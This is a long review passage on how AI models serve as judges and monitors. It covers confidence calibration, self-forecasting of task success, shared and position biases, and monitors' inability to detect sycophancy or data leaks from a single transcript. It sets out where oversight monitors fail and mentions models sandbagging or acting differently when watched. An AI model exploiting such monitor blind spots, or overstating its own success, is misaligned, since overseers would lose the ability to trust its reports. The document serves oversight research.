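A model that starts out overconfident might correct itself once it has failed a few times. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts, each for one Python task. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the prompt. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If it accepts a share $a$ of the tasks it can solve and a share $b$ of those it can't, its average profit per contract in dollars is

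$$\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

Accepting everything gives zero, and so does declining everything. Perfect foresight gives 50 cents.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, and its profit rose. By the fifth contract, it was accepting only about half the time. Its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at recognising which tasks it could solve. It had in effect raised its threshold for accepting a contract, as an operator could do to correct for Judge C's inflated confidence in the earlier example. No model fully corrected its forecasts, and the average predicted chance of success stayed above 50% even though the models had failed half the time.

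The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, allowing for some risk aversion. This suggests that the stated probabilities are connected to what the models do, and that better forecasts would lead to better decisions. Feedback on past verdicts might teach an overseer to decline more often without teaching it which cases to decline. Someone would also have to check enough verdicts to provide that feedback.

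### Forecasts during and after the work

Models' forecasts do not always improve as they work through a task. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 software repairs, asking for a new estimate of the chance of success after every command or other use of a tool. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence first rose quickly on the tasks they later solved, which improved their AUROC. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they later failed, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after the first step. Reasoning models, this time with their reasoning switched on, did no better than the others.

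In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked these questions of separate copies of the model that did the work. The tasks were 100 harder software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. One copy inspected the code and the problem before work began, others read the work in progress, and another reviewed the finished repair. None of them could run tests.

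| Model | Repairs that worked | Average estimate on review | AUROC before work | AUROC on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

When Gemini 3 Pro reviewed repairs, it estimated an average 77% chance of success, but only 22% of them worked. Its forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so it rated almost no tasks as doubtful.

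Reviewing a finished repair is a judge's job, so these results apply directly to overseers. The reviewer had more information than the copy that made the forecast, yet all three models had a slightly lower AUROC when reviewing, though none of the differences is statistically significant with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair reassures the reviewer. One copy of a model gave a 45% chance of adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, because the work required an exact internal name that it could not look up. The reviewing copy saw a tidy repair and gave 82%, but the repair had failed. Similarly, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success on a terminal task that it solved once in 32 attempts, but on review it rated 31 of those attempts as successes.

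Copies that read the work in progress usually became less confident. Estimates fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, by about the same amount whether or not the repair eventually worked. Barkan and colleagues instead saw confidence rise in Sonnet models. Here the tasks were harder and a separate copy gave the estimates, and either difference could explain the opposite result. In both studies, later estimates were often no more informative than early ones.

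Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. GPT's fell by 0.11 on working repairs and 0.12 on failed ones, so the instruction gave it almost no help in telling them apart. Rescaling the original estimates reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But with an AUROC of 0.58, a well-calibrated reviewer would have to give most repairs an estimate near 35%, making it almost as unhelpful as Judge A. Claude's estimates fell by 0.16 on failed repairs and 0.08 on working ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This may be a real improvement, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

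Asking several models does not easily solve the problem. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before work began on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Self-knowledge or a general sense of difficulty?

A model may correctly predict that it will fail a task from the task's general difficulty alone, just as a student may predict a poor mark in quantum mechanics knowing only that most students find it hard. The forecast shows privileged self-knowledge only if the model has information about its own success that another model with the same evidence would lack. If an overseer relies only on a general sense of difficulty, another model could forecast its errors just as well. The overseer will also not flag weaknesses that other models don't share, which are the cases where passing the work to a different judge would help most.

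Kadavath and colleagues tested for self-knowledge by comparing two models of the same size and design but with different training data, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 46.3% on questions that only it got right and 40.8% on those that only Model B got right. Model B's averages were 47.7% on the questions that only it got right and 40.9% on the others. P(IK) therefore contained some information specific to each model, but the difference was only about six points.

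Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama3-70B to predict which questions it would answer correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and trained the unrelated Qwen2.5-72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This tie is weak evidence by itself, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would work about as well. When both models were also given Llama's answers, Qwen predicted better than Llama, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

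The practical case for an outside predictor is stronger. Xiao and colleagues trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on the records of eight models. Its AUROC for predicting Llama3-70B's correctness was 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own confidence. A record of past errors can therefore be a better guide to correctness than asking the model, though the comparison doesn't rule out self-knowledge in Llama, because only the outside predictor was trained for the task.

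Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own results on nine evaluations. Most concerned behaviour, such as giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, but one measured which subjects a model finds hard. The researchers first estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself. Let $r$ be the correlation between one model's results and the average of the other models' results, and let $c$ be the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. The share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is then at most

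$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2.$$

Only about 4% of the variation in subject difficulty was specific to individual models. When models had seen the exact questions, their forecasts of their own accuracy correlated at 0.43 with their results. When they were asked to forecast the accuracy of capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.40. Other models' actual results correlated at 0.83, making them the best guide to a model's weak subjects. A test with so little individual variation can hardly reveal self-knowledge.

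Self-knowledge could show up more on the behavioural evaluations, where the specific share reached about 97%. Yet across all nine evaluations, the models' predictions matched their own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.25). Addressing the model as "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also found that models have no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. One of their examples shows a risk for judges. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved an arithmetic problem correctly, but they changed their answers in at least nine of ten attempts when the prompt included an added false statement. Asked whether the addition would change their answer, both said no.

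Other experiments do find some kind of privileged access. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour in other cases. When a model from another family had given the same answer, its explanation helped less. Part of this advantage could come from reasoning that only the original model had seen, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before they answer.

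In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's own activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported it before the concept could have affected their written output, so they were not inferring it from that output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this ability to particular components of open models and suggests that training partly suppresses it. Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections, with no false alarms. When the researchers removed the internal signal associated with refusing requests, the model detected 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms.

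So models have some access to their internal states, although Lindsey calls it highly unreliable. None of these three studies tests whether a model can predict its own errors. An injected concept is a strong, artificial signal, and a gap in a model's knowledge may not produce a comparable one.

Kim and Moon's work on images helps explain why the evidence is so mixed. Forecasts that models made before solving anything identified the harder of two kinds of task in 52% of pairs, weighted by the size of the gap. This is close to chance, so the forecasts did not reflect even a general sense of what is hard. The other models' average accuracy identified the harder kind in 94% of pairs. Kim and Moon then adjusted both the forecasts and the results to remove whatever the other models' accuracy could explain. The remaining correlation, which measures a model's knowledge of its own peculiarities, averaged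 0.12, with a margin of error that included zero.

The result changed once the models had attempted some questions. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probabilities it gave to its own answers. The corresponding correlation was 0.26. The confidence the models stated right after each answer reflected little of this information. Training them to forecast their accuracy taught them how accurate they were overall, but not which kinds of task they found hard.

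To predict how well an overseer will judge a new kind of case, an operator would therefore do better to have it judge a small sample and look at the probabilities behind its verdicts than to ask it in advance. The evidence for this comes from models answering questions about images, so the advice is useful only if a judge's probabilities are similarly informative about its verdicts.

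## Does a judge's confidence show which of its verdicts are wrong?

Judges are usually more confident in their right verdicts than in their wrong ones, and for some recent judges the difference is large enough to be useful. Confidence is a poor guide when a judge makes the same mistake every time it sees a given case. Most judges also overstate their chance of being right, but that matters less to an operator who has checked enough past verdicts to know by how much.

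### Four ways to obtain a judge's confidence

The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to prompt it for a verdict and a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, including those that an operator can reach only through a company's interface. However, the model generates the number as text, and the number can depend on the wording of the request as well as on the case. Models also tend to reuse a few round numbers. If a judge writes 90 for most cases, no threshold can separate them. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, reduced this problem by weighting each digit the model could have written by its probability, which gives a finer score at no extra cost.

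A second way is to read the probability of the verdict itself. Before a model writes "A" or "B", it computes a score for each, called a logit. If the logits are $l_A$ and $l_B$, the probability of A is

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{l_A}}{e^{l_A} + e^{l_B}},$$

and the judge's confidence is the larger of $p(A)$ and $p(B)$. This can mislead when the judge reasons before its verdict. Once the reasoning has settled on A, the letter A is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was wrong. Many companies also no longer provide these probabilities. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Claude models have never offered them, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI offers them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations.

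The third way is to run the judge on the same case several times, with some randomness in its output, and count how often it gives the same verdict. If it chooses A in eight runs out of ten, its confidence in A is 80%. This multiplies the computation needed, and it misses any mistake that the judge makes in every run.

When a judge compares two answers, an operator can also swap their places. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first has revealed that position decided its verdict. If the judge gives probabilities, the operator can average them over the two orders. Let $p_1(x, y)$ be the probability it gives to the first answer when it sees $x$ and then $y$. The averaged probability that A is better is

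$$\bar{p}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,p_1(A,B) + 1 - p_1(B,A)\,\bigr].$$

If a judge is 90% confident in answer A when A is shown first but only 40% confident when A is shown second, averaging the two gives 65%. Swapping the order can't reveal a preference for longer answers, because it doesn't change which answer is longer.

A judge's confidence in a single answer partly indicates whether that answer would change if the options were reordered. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tested models that return decisions instead of text. In 79 of 82 combinations of model and dataset, average confidence was lower on the questions where reordering changed the answer. Low confidence was a much less consistent sign of social bias, because confident answers were more biased in some models and less biased in others.

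### How far judges overstate their confidence

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three methods on 14 judges, using JudgeBench. This benchmark has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, with one correct answer and one subtly wrong answer in each pair. The table gives results for six judges. Accuracy is from the runs with stated confidence, and the other columns give ECE, where 0 is perfect.

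| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 | 0.185 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.345 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7% | 0.310 | 0.151 | – |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 0.474 | 0.543 | 0.535 |

Repeated sampling made calibration worse for most of these judges, apparently because their runs tended to agree even when the verdict was wrong. With ten samples, GPT-4.1 had a Brier score of 0.346 and an error rate of 0.369. The two would be equal if it were 100% confident in every verdict, so its ten runs must have agreed on almost every pair. R1-Distill-Llama, which reasons at length before it answers, was an exception. Its runs may have disagreed more often because each could reason its way to a different verdict.

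GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 were both badly calibrated judges, yet their confidence still gave some information about which verdicts were right. ECE doesn't measure this, but Tian and colleagues also looked at verdicts with stated confidence within 10 points of either end of the scale. For GPT-4.1, 38% of verdicts fell in this range, and 83% of those were right, against 63% overall. For Llama 3.3, 43% of verdicts fell in this range, and 54% of those were right, against 42% overall.

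Some of the accuracies are hard to believe. Mistral Nemo chose the correct answer in only 20% of pairs and GPT-4.1 nano in 27%, when random guessing would give 50%. Tian and colleagues don't explain this. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later reported 71.7% for GPT-4.1 on the same benchmark, more than eight points above the earlier figure. If something in the earlier set-up lowered accuracy, it also exaggerated the overconfidence, so the reported gaps between confidence and accuracy may be too large.

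Tian and colleagues also had one model read the other judges' verdicts and explanations before giving a final verdict. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy was 86.3% and ECE 0.064, compared with 80.0% and 0.108 for a majority vote. With GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at 49.7% and ECE rose to 0.441. The benefit therefore depended on how well the final model could use the explanations.

Newer judges can be better calibrated with the right prompt. Hsiao asked ten models whether texts were faithful to their sources, using 2,700 cases. One version of the prompt warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue for both verdicts before choosing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error fell from 0.091 to 0.033 and GPT-5.4's from 0.127 to 0.091, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-4.1's calibration improved too, but its balanced accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the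 calibration improvement came from the warning. A warning can lower confidence on every case alike, as the instruction to look for bugs did when GPT reviewed software repairs, so these results don't show that the judges got better at finding their errors.

Hsiao's results also challenge the common advice to prefer token probabilities. On subjective qualities of summaries, token probabilities remained more reliable for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence remained more reliable for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The better method therefore depends on the model, and an operator who replaces a judge needs to test the choice again.

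The accuracy of stated confidence also varies widely between models when they answer questions themselves. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

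Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. For models that got most questions right, a fairer comparison is a constant forecast, in which the model always states its own overall accuracy $a$ and scores $a(1-a)$. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67% of the time, so its constant forecast would score 0.220. Its actual score of 0.191 was better than that, though worse than the score for random guessing. Flash-Lite's constant forecast would score 0.247, far better than its actual 0.367. Flash-Lite gave nearly every answer a confidence either near 25% or above 80%, and the answers in the upper group were often wrong.

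The best models usually stated about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions. A judge would do the equivalent by stating 50% on a pair it can't decide, and this ability needs a separate test.

### Finding the wrong verdicts

Li and colleagues tested this use of confidence. They mainly studied JEV, a service from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. They compared it with sixteen other judges. The language models among these also had to state a probability for each verdict without an explanation. All four researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, and they acknowledge support from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a centre at their university, and OpenAI, which gave them credits to use its models. They list no support from TypeSafe AI.

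The table gives the AUROC of each judge's confidence. RewardBench contains mostly ordinary comparisons between chatbot replies, and in HaluEval the judge decides whether an answer fits the supplied evidence.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.875 | 0.745 | 0.827 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.831 |

These values are far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that models reached when they reviewed software repairs. Models may be better at assessing their own judgments when they compare two answers, and GPT-6 is also a newer model. GPT-6's result on JudgeBench is the most encouraging because the benchmark is hard and the confidence score was only a number the model stated.

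The HaluEval figures probably make both judges look worse than they are. A person checked 240 HaluEval answers against the evidence and found that only 10 of JEV's 30 apparent errors on them were real. The other 20 came from wrong or doubtful labels. When a label is wrong, a correct verdict given with high confidence is counted as a confident error.

Even judges with a high AUROC make some confident errors, and the share of errors that are confident varies greatly between judges. On JudgeBench, JEV made 12% of its errors with at least 90% confidence, compared with 25% for GPT-6 and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An operator who reviewed only the Gemini verdicts below 90% confidence would have caught only about a third of its errors.

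Swapping the order of the answers helped most with judges like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a confidence of at least 90% in about half of the verdicts that changed after a swap. Averaging over both orders raised its AUROC across RewardBench and JudgeBench from 0.817 to 0.905. JEV changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but only three of those verdicts had a confidence of 90% or more. Averaging barely changed its AUROC, from 0.863 to 0.858, because its confidence was already low on the pairs where a swap changed the verdict.

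JEV's confidence was good enough to decide which cases needed a better judge. Li and colleagues set a confidence threshold of 90% using 96 pairs, then applied it to 1,610 others. JEV decided 68.5% of these, and GPT-6 decided the rest, which included 85% of the pairs JEV got wrong. Together they were right 93.4% of the time, against 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's price. On two harder sets, where JEV alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the researchers used 100 labeled pairs per set to choose stricter thresholds. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but JEV had to send GPT-6 74% of the pairs. Afrin and Shihab (2026) found in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a correction to a judge's confidence that works on one task can fail on another, so such thresholds need to be checked on each new task.

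JEV's confidence was worse at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. Li and colleagues tested this with RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in several styles. The AUROC fell from 0.84 when both answers had the same style to 0.76 when the wrong one was more elaborate. JEV's accuracy also fell, from 85.4% to 76.6%, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

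Confidence did not show which verdicts were wrong in a test on 200 general responses that came without a reference or source text. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response contained a hallucination. They agreed with human labels 53.5%, 54.0% and 56.0% of the time, which is close to chance because half the responses had each label. Yet their average confidence was 91%, 94% and 96%. JEV's confidence was unrelated to its errors (AUROC 0.498), so no confidence threshold could have separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. On summaries that came with the original documents, the same judges agreed with the labels about 69% of the time. The missing text may explain the difference, but the two samples also differed in content and in how people had labeled them.

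### Why a repeated bias looks like certainty

Suppose a judge chooses between answers A and B by computing a score, and picks A when the score is above zero:

$$\text{score} = d + \ell + b + \varepsilon.$$

Here $d$ is how much better A is on its merits, as far as the judge can see them, $\ell$ is an undeserved bonus for a feature of A such as its length, $b$ is a bonus for coming first, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that changes from run to run. Suppose B is the better answer, with $d = -1$, $\ell = 3$, $b = 0$, and noise between $-1$ and 1. The score then lies between 1 and 3 on every run, so the judge always picks A, which it would never do without the bonus $\ell$.

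Repeated sampling averages out only $\varepsilon$. It estimates how often the judge gives a verdict, not how often that verdict is right. If a judge would give the wrong verdict on a case in 95% of runs, ten runs will show about 95% agreement, and the majority will almost certainly be wrong. A thousand runs would only measure the 95% more precisely. Token probabilities have the same weakness, since the bonus raises the probability of writing "A". The judge's stated confidence may also be high if the judge finds A convincing for the same bad reason.

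Swapping the answers changes $b$ to $-b$, so averaging over both orders removes this simple kind of position bias but leaves $\ell$ unchanged. That is why JEV's confidence remained less informative on the elaborate wrong answers even though Li and colleagues had averaged both orders. Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of a false belief about the subject, because such a belief, like $\ell$, favours the same answer in either order.

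*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often models are wrong when they answer a question consistently. Fifty-three participants in a university course each used their own prompts to collect 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often but was slightly more accurate on the same cases.

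Many of GPT-4.1's mistakes were too regular to be chance. On 28% of the questions, it was consistently wrong for every participant who tried them. A few of these questions may have faulty answer keys. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of them.

Checking a judge's verdict with another company's model removes only the biases that the two models don't share. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of the questions Ding compared, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15 (67%), against about 31% expected by chance. The sample is small, but it suggests that judges from different companies can agree because they share a bias.

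### When a model rates its own answer

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's, meaning the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the user's turn or the assistant's and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They tested six open models on four-option MMLU questions, repeating this for every option.

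The models were more confident when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high". For stated percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 also had differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. On mathematics and other questions without fixed options, the open models' average differences were between 8 and 20 points.

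In the multiple-choice test, the researchers put the answers in the assistant's turn themselves, so the models could not have relied on a memory of good reasoning. The label alone seems to have raised their confidence. The wording could explain part of the difference, since the percentage prompt used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

Moving the answer to the user's turn also improved calibration, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any drop in confidence would have done the same. Three of the four options were always wrong, and the models were generally overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear difference in how confidence changed between right and wrong answers. Moving the answer may therefore reduce overconfidence without helping to find errors. Confidence also remained too high. The four options' probabilities should add up to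 100%, but even in the user's turn they added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on the method.

A judge of another system's work usually avoids this source of overconfidence because it receives the work in the user's turn, but a model that grades its own answer later in the same conversation is still affected. An operator can easily avoid the problem by starting a new conversation and presenting the answer as somebody else's. The model may still be overconfident for other reasons, since the separate copies that reviewed software repairs greatly overestimated how many of the repairs worked.

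The effect may also apply when a judge of other systems' work rates its own verdicts. A judge that first picks an answer and then states its confidence is rating a verdict in its own turn. An operator could instead show the case to a fresh copy of the judge, present the verdict as a user's opinion, and ask how likely it is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested answers to questions, not verdicts, so it is still unknown whether this would lower a judge's confidence more on its wrong verdicts than on its right ones.

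## Do judges say they cannot tell when the evidence does not settle the matter?

Suppose a user tells an assistant that Canberra is the capital of Australia and asks whether that is right. The assistant agrees. A judge has to decide whether the assistant is sycophantic, meaning that it would have agreed whatever the user believed. An honest assistant would also have agreed, because Canberra is the capital. To tell the two apart, the judge would have to see the assistant's reply to a user who believes the capital is Sydney. With only the first conversation, the judge should say that it can't tell.

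When the evidence does not settle the matter, judges seldom say so. In most tests they pick a side much more often than they decline to decide, even when the prompt offers a label for declining. Changing the prompt can make them decline more often, but some judges then also decline cases they could have decided.

Xin Xu gave seven models transcripts about 40 claims in which the assistant's verdict matched the user's view. The models' average balanced accuracy at spotting sycophancy was 49.6%, and none was more than 1.3 points from chance. Detecting sycophancy depends on comparing two runs, as does detecting several other behaviors that overseers look for, such as a model acting differently when it believes someone is watching or underperforming on purpose. Xu measured only sycophancy and data leaks, so applying the results to these other behaviors is an analogy.

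### Why skill does not help

The limit on any monitor that sees a single transcript, ½ + TV/2, follows in a few lines. Let $A$ be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. Let $P_0(A)$ be the chance that an honest assistant's transcript falls in $A$, and $P_1(A)$ the same chance for a sycophantic assistant. The monitor blocks everything outside $A$, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[P_0(A) - P_1(A)\bigr].$$

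The total variation distance is the largest value that the last bracket can take for any set of transcripts:

$$\text{TV}(P_0, P_1) = \max_A \bigl[P_0(A) - P_1(A)\bigr].$$

So no monitor, however intelligent, can score above ½ + TV/2. A monitor reaches that limit if it approves exactly the transcripts more likely to come from an honest assistant.

In the Canberra case, $P_0(A)$ equals $P_1(A)$ for every set $A$, so TV is 0 and every monitor scores 50%, whether it approves everything, blocks everything or tosses a coin. If no transcript could come from both assistants, some set $A$ would have $P_0(A) = 1$ and $P_1(A) = 0$, so TV would be 1 and the best possible score would be 100%.

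Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose sycophantic and honest assistants are equally common, and sycophantic ones flatter the user in 40% of replies while honest ones do so in 10%. TV is then 0.3, and a monitor that blocks every flattering reply reaches the maximum accuracy of 65%. Its verdict is right 80% of the time when the reply contains flattery and 60% of the time when it doesn't. It could give a verdict only on the quarter of replies that contain flattery and abstain on the rest. A monitor shouldn't abstain merely because a transcript falls short of proof, since the transcript can still be useful evidence.

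Xu also divides a monitor's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts. Let $\text{TV}_H$ be the largest difference that monitors with a given body of knowledge could exploit. Then

$$1 - \text{BA} = \underbrace{\frac{1 - \text{TV}}{2}}_{\text{evidence}} + \underbrace{\frac{\text{TV} - \text{TV}_H}{2}}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\frac{1 + \text{TV}_H}{2} - \text{BA}}_{\text{use}}.$$

The first part comes from the limits of the evidence and the second from the limits of the monitor's ability. The third part is what the monitor loses by not using knowledge it has, as when monitors approved a blood type given as a delivery address. A monitor reporting its competence honestly would say "nobody could tell from this" for the first part and "I can't tell" for the second.

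### What a monitor needs besides the transcript

Most of Xu's experiments concern leaks of another customer's data. Detecting these leaks also depends on a second run, because a leaked value would change if the other customer's data changed. Xu varied what the monitor received and whether the prompt included a rule for comparing values. The table gives average balanced accuracy.

| What the monitor had | No rule | With the rule |
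|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The reply and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The reply and the customer's true record | 68.2% | 100% |

The rule for two runs was to block the reply if the stated value differed between them and approve it otherwise. Monitors that had only the reply were told to imagine the second run and apply the same rule. This did not help. They mostly repeated the value they had already seen, so their imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time.

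Information was also of limited use without a procedure. One model had the customer's true record and still scored 49%. With both the record and the rule, all six models tested scored perfectly, so they were able to compare two values. When a monitor fails on such a case, its operator may need to change the information it receives and the prompt's instructions for using that information, and may not need a more capable model.

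The remedy was less reliable for sycophancy. With two runs and a rule, scores averaged 83.9% but ranged from 50% to 100% across models. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on leaks but 50% on sycophancy, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). Monitors with a single run stayed at chance on sessions of 2 to 64 turns, since a longer transcript still showed only one run.

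An operator who uses a second run must also decide what to compare, because assistants reword their replies. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When told to block any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also blocked 75.7% of clean replies. Two runs may not be enough if the assistant's behaviour is partly random. To detect a shift of size $\varepsilon$ in how often it gives an answer, an operator needs a number of runs proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, or on the order of 100 runs under each condition for a shift of 10 percentage points.

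### How often monitors admit that they cannot tell

Xu then offered monitors a third option, "cannot verify", on leak cases where TV was 0. Xu relied on a proof that these cases were undecidable because two frontier models had wrongly certified an earlier version of the test. The monitors chose the third option 12.6% of the time on average, and the highest rate for any model was 24%.

Abstention was the best choice in all of these cases. A verdict had an even chance of being wrong, so under the earlier penalties of five units for an error and one for a referral, the average penalty would be 2.5 units for a verdict and one for an abstention. Most models instead leaned heavily towards one verdict. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean replies. The system would look safe to an operator who saw only Llama's approvals and constantly leaking to one who saw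 only Claude's blocks.

The monitors showed some distrust of their own guesses. When the value they imagined differed from the one in the reply, the rule required them to block it, but they did so only 15% of the time. It was sensible to ignore a discrepancy they had invented, but they still had no grounds for approving the reply.

Current judges may abstain on more than 12.6% of undecidable cases. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and Xu limited their answers to 140 tokens (roughly 100 words), which left little room to reason about what was missing. Adding one sentence to the prompt had raised the same monitors' accuracy by 25 points on another test, so a different prompt might change how often they abstain. The 12.6% figure covers only undecidable cases, so it can't show whether the monitors abstained more often on those than on cases they could decide.

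### Choosing a side when the evidence conflicts

Evidence can also fail to settle a case when it points both ways. One claim in Haoran Xu's fact-checking study was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. The dataset labels the claim as conflicting. A panel of three older judges could have chosen that label but answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 96%.

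Haoran Xu tested four newer judges on 150 conflicting claims and on 35 labeled in the dataset as having insufficient evidence. The table shows how often each judge chose a side anyway. The last two columns give results on the conflicting claims when Xu changed the prompt or the procedure.

| Judge | Conflicting | Insufficient | Conflicting, neutral prompt | Conflicting, after listing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
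| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 63.3% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 64.4% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 63.1% | 38.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 59.3% | 25.0% |

The main prompt strongly encouraged judges to answer "conflicting". It listed four situations that called for the label, told judges not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three worked examples. A neutral prompt that only named and briefly defined the four labels roughly doubled the rate for the two proprietary models and nearly tripled it for Mistral. Operators who only add a label for declining should therefore expect judges to underuse it.

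The strong prompt seems to have made judges mislabel more one-sided claims as "conflicting". Haoran Xu's text is inconsistent about the direction of this effect, but the measured differences imply between 2 and 15 more false "conflicting" labels per 100 one-sided claims, depending on the model. The prompt prevented between 23 and 57 unjustified one-sided verdicts per model, so it was still worth using if the two kinds of error matter equally.

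Checking confidence scores would not have caught most of these verdicts. The older panel was well calibrated on one-sided claims, with an expected calibration error of 0.07. But when it chose a side on conflicting claims, its average confidence was 90%, close to the 93% it averaged when it correctly chose a side on other claims. Majority voting also hid useful dissent in 13 of 27 such verdicts, where two judges outvoted a third that had declined to take a side.

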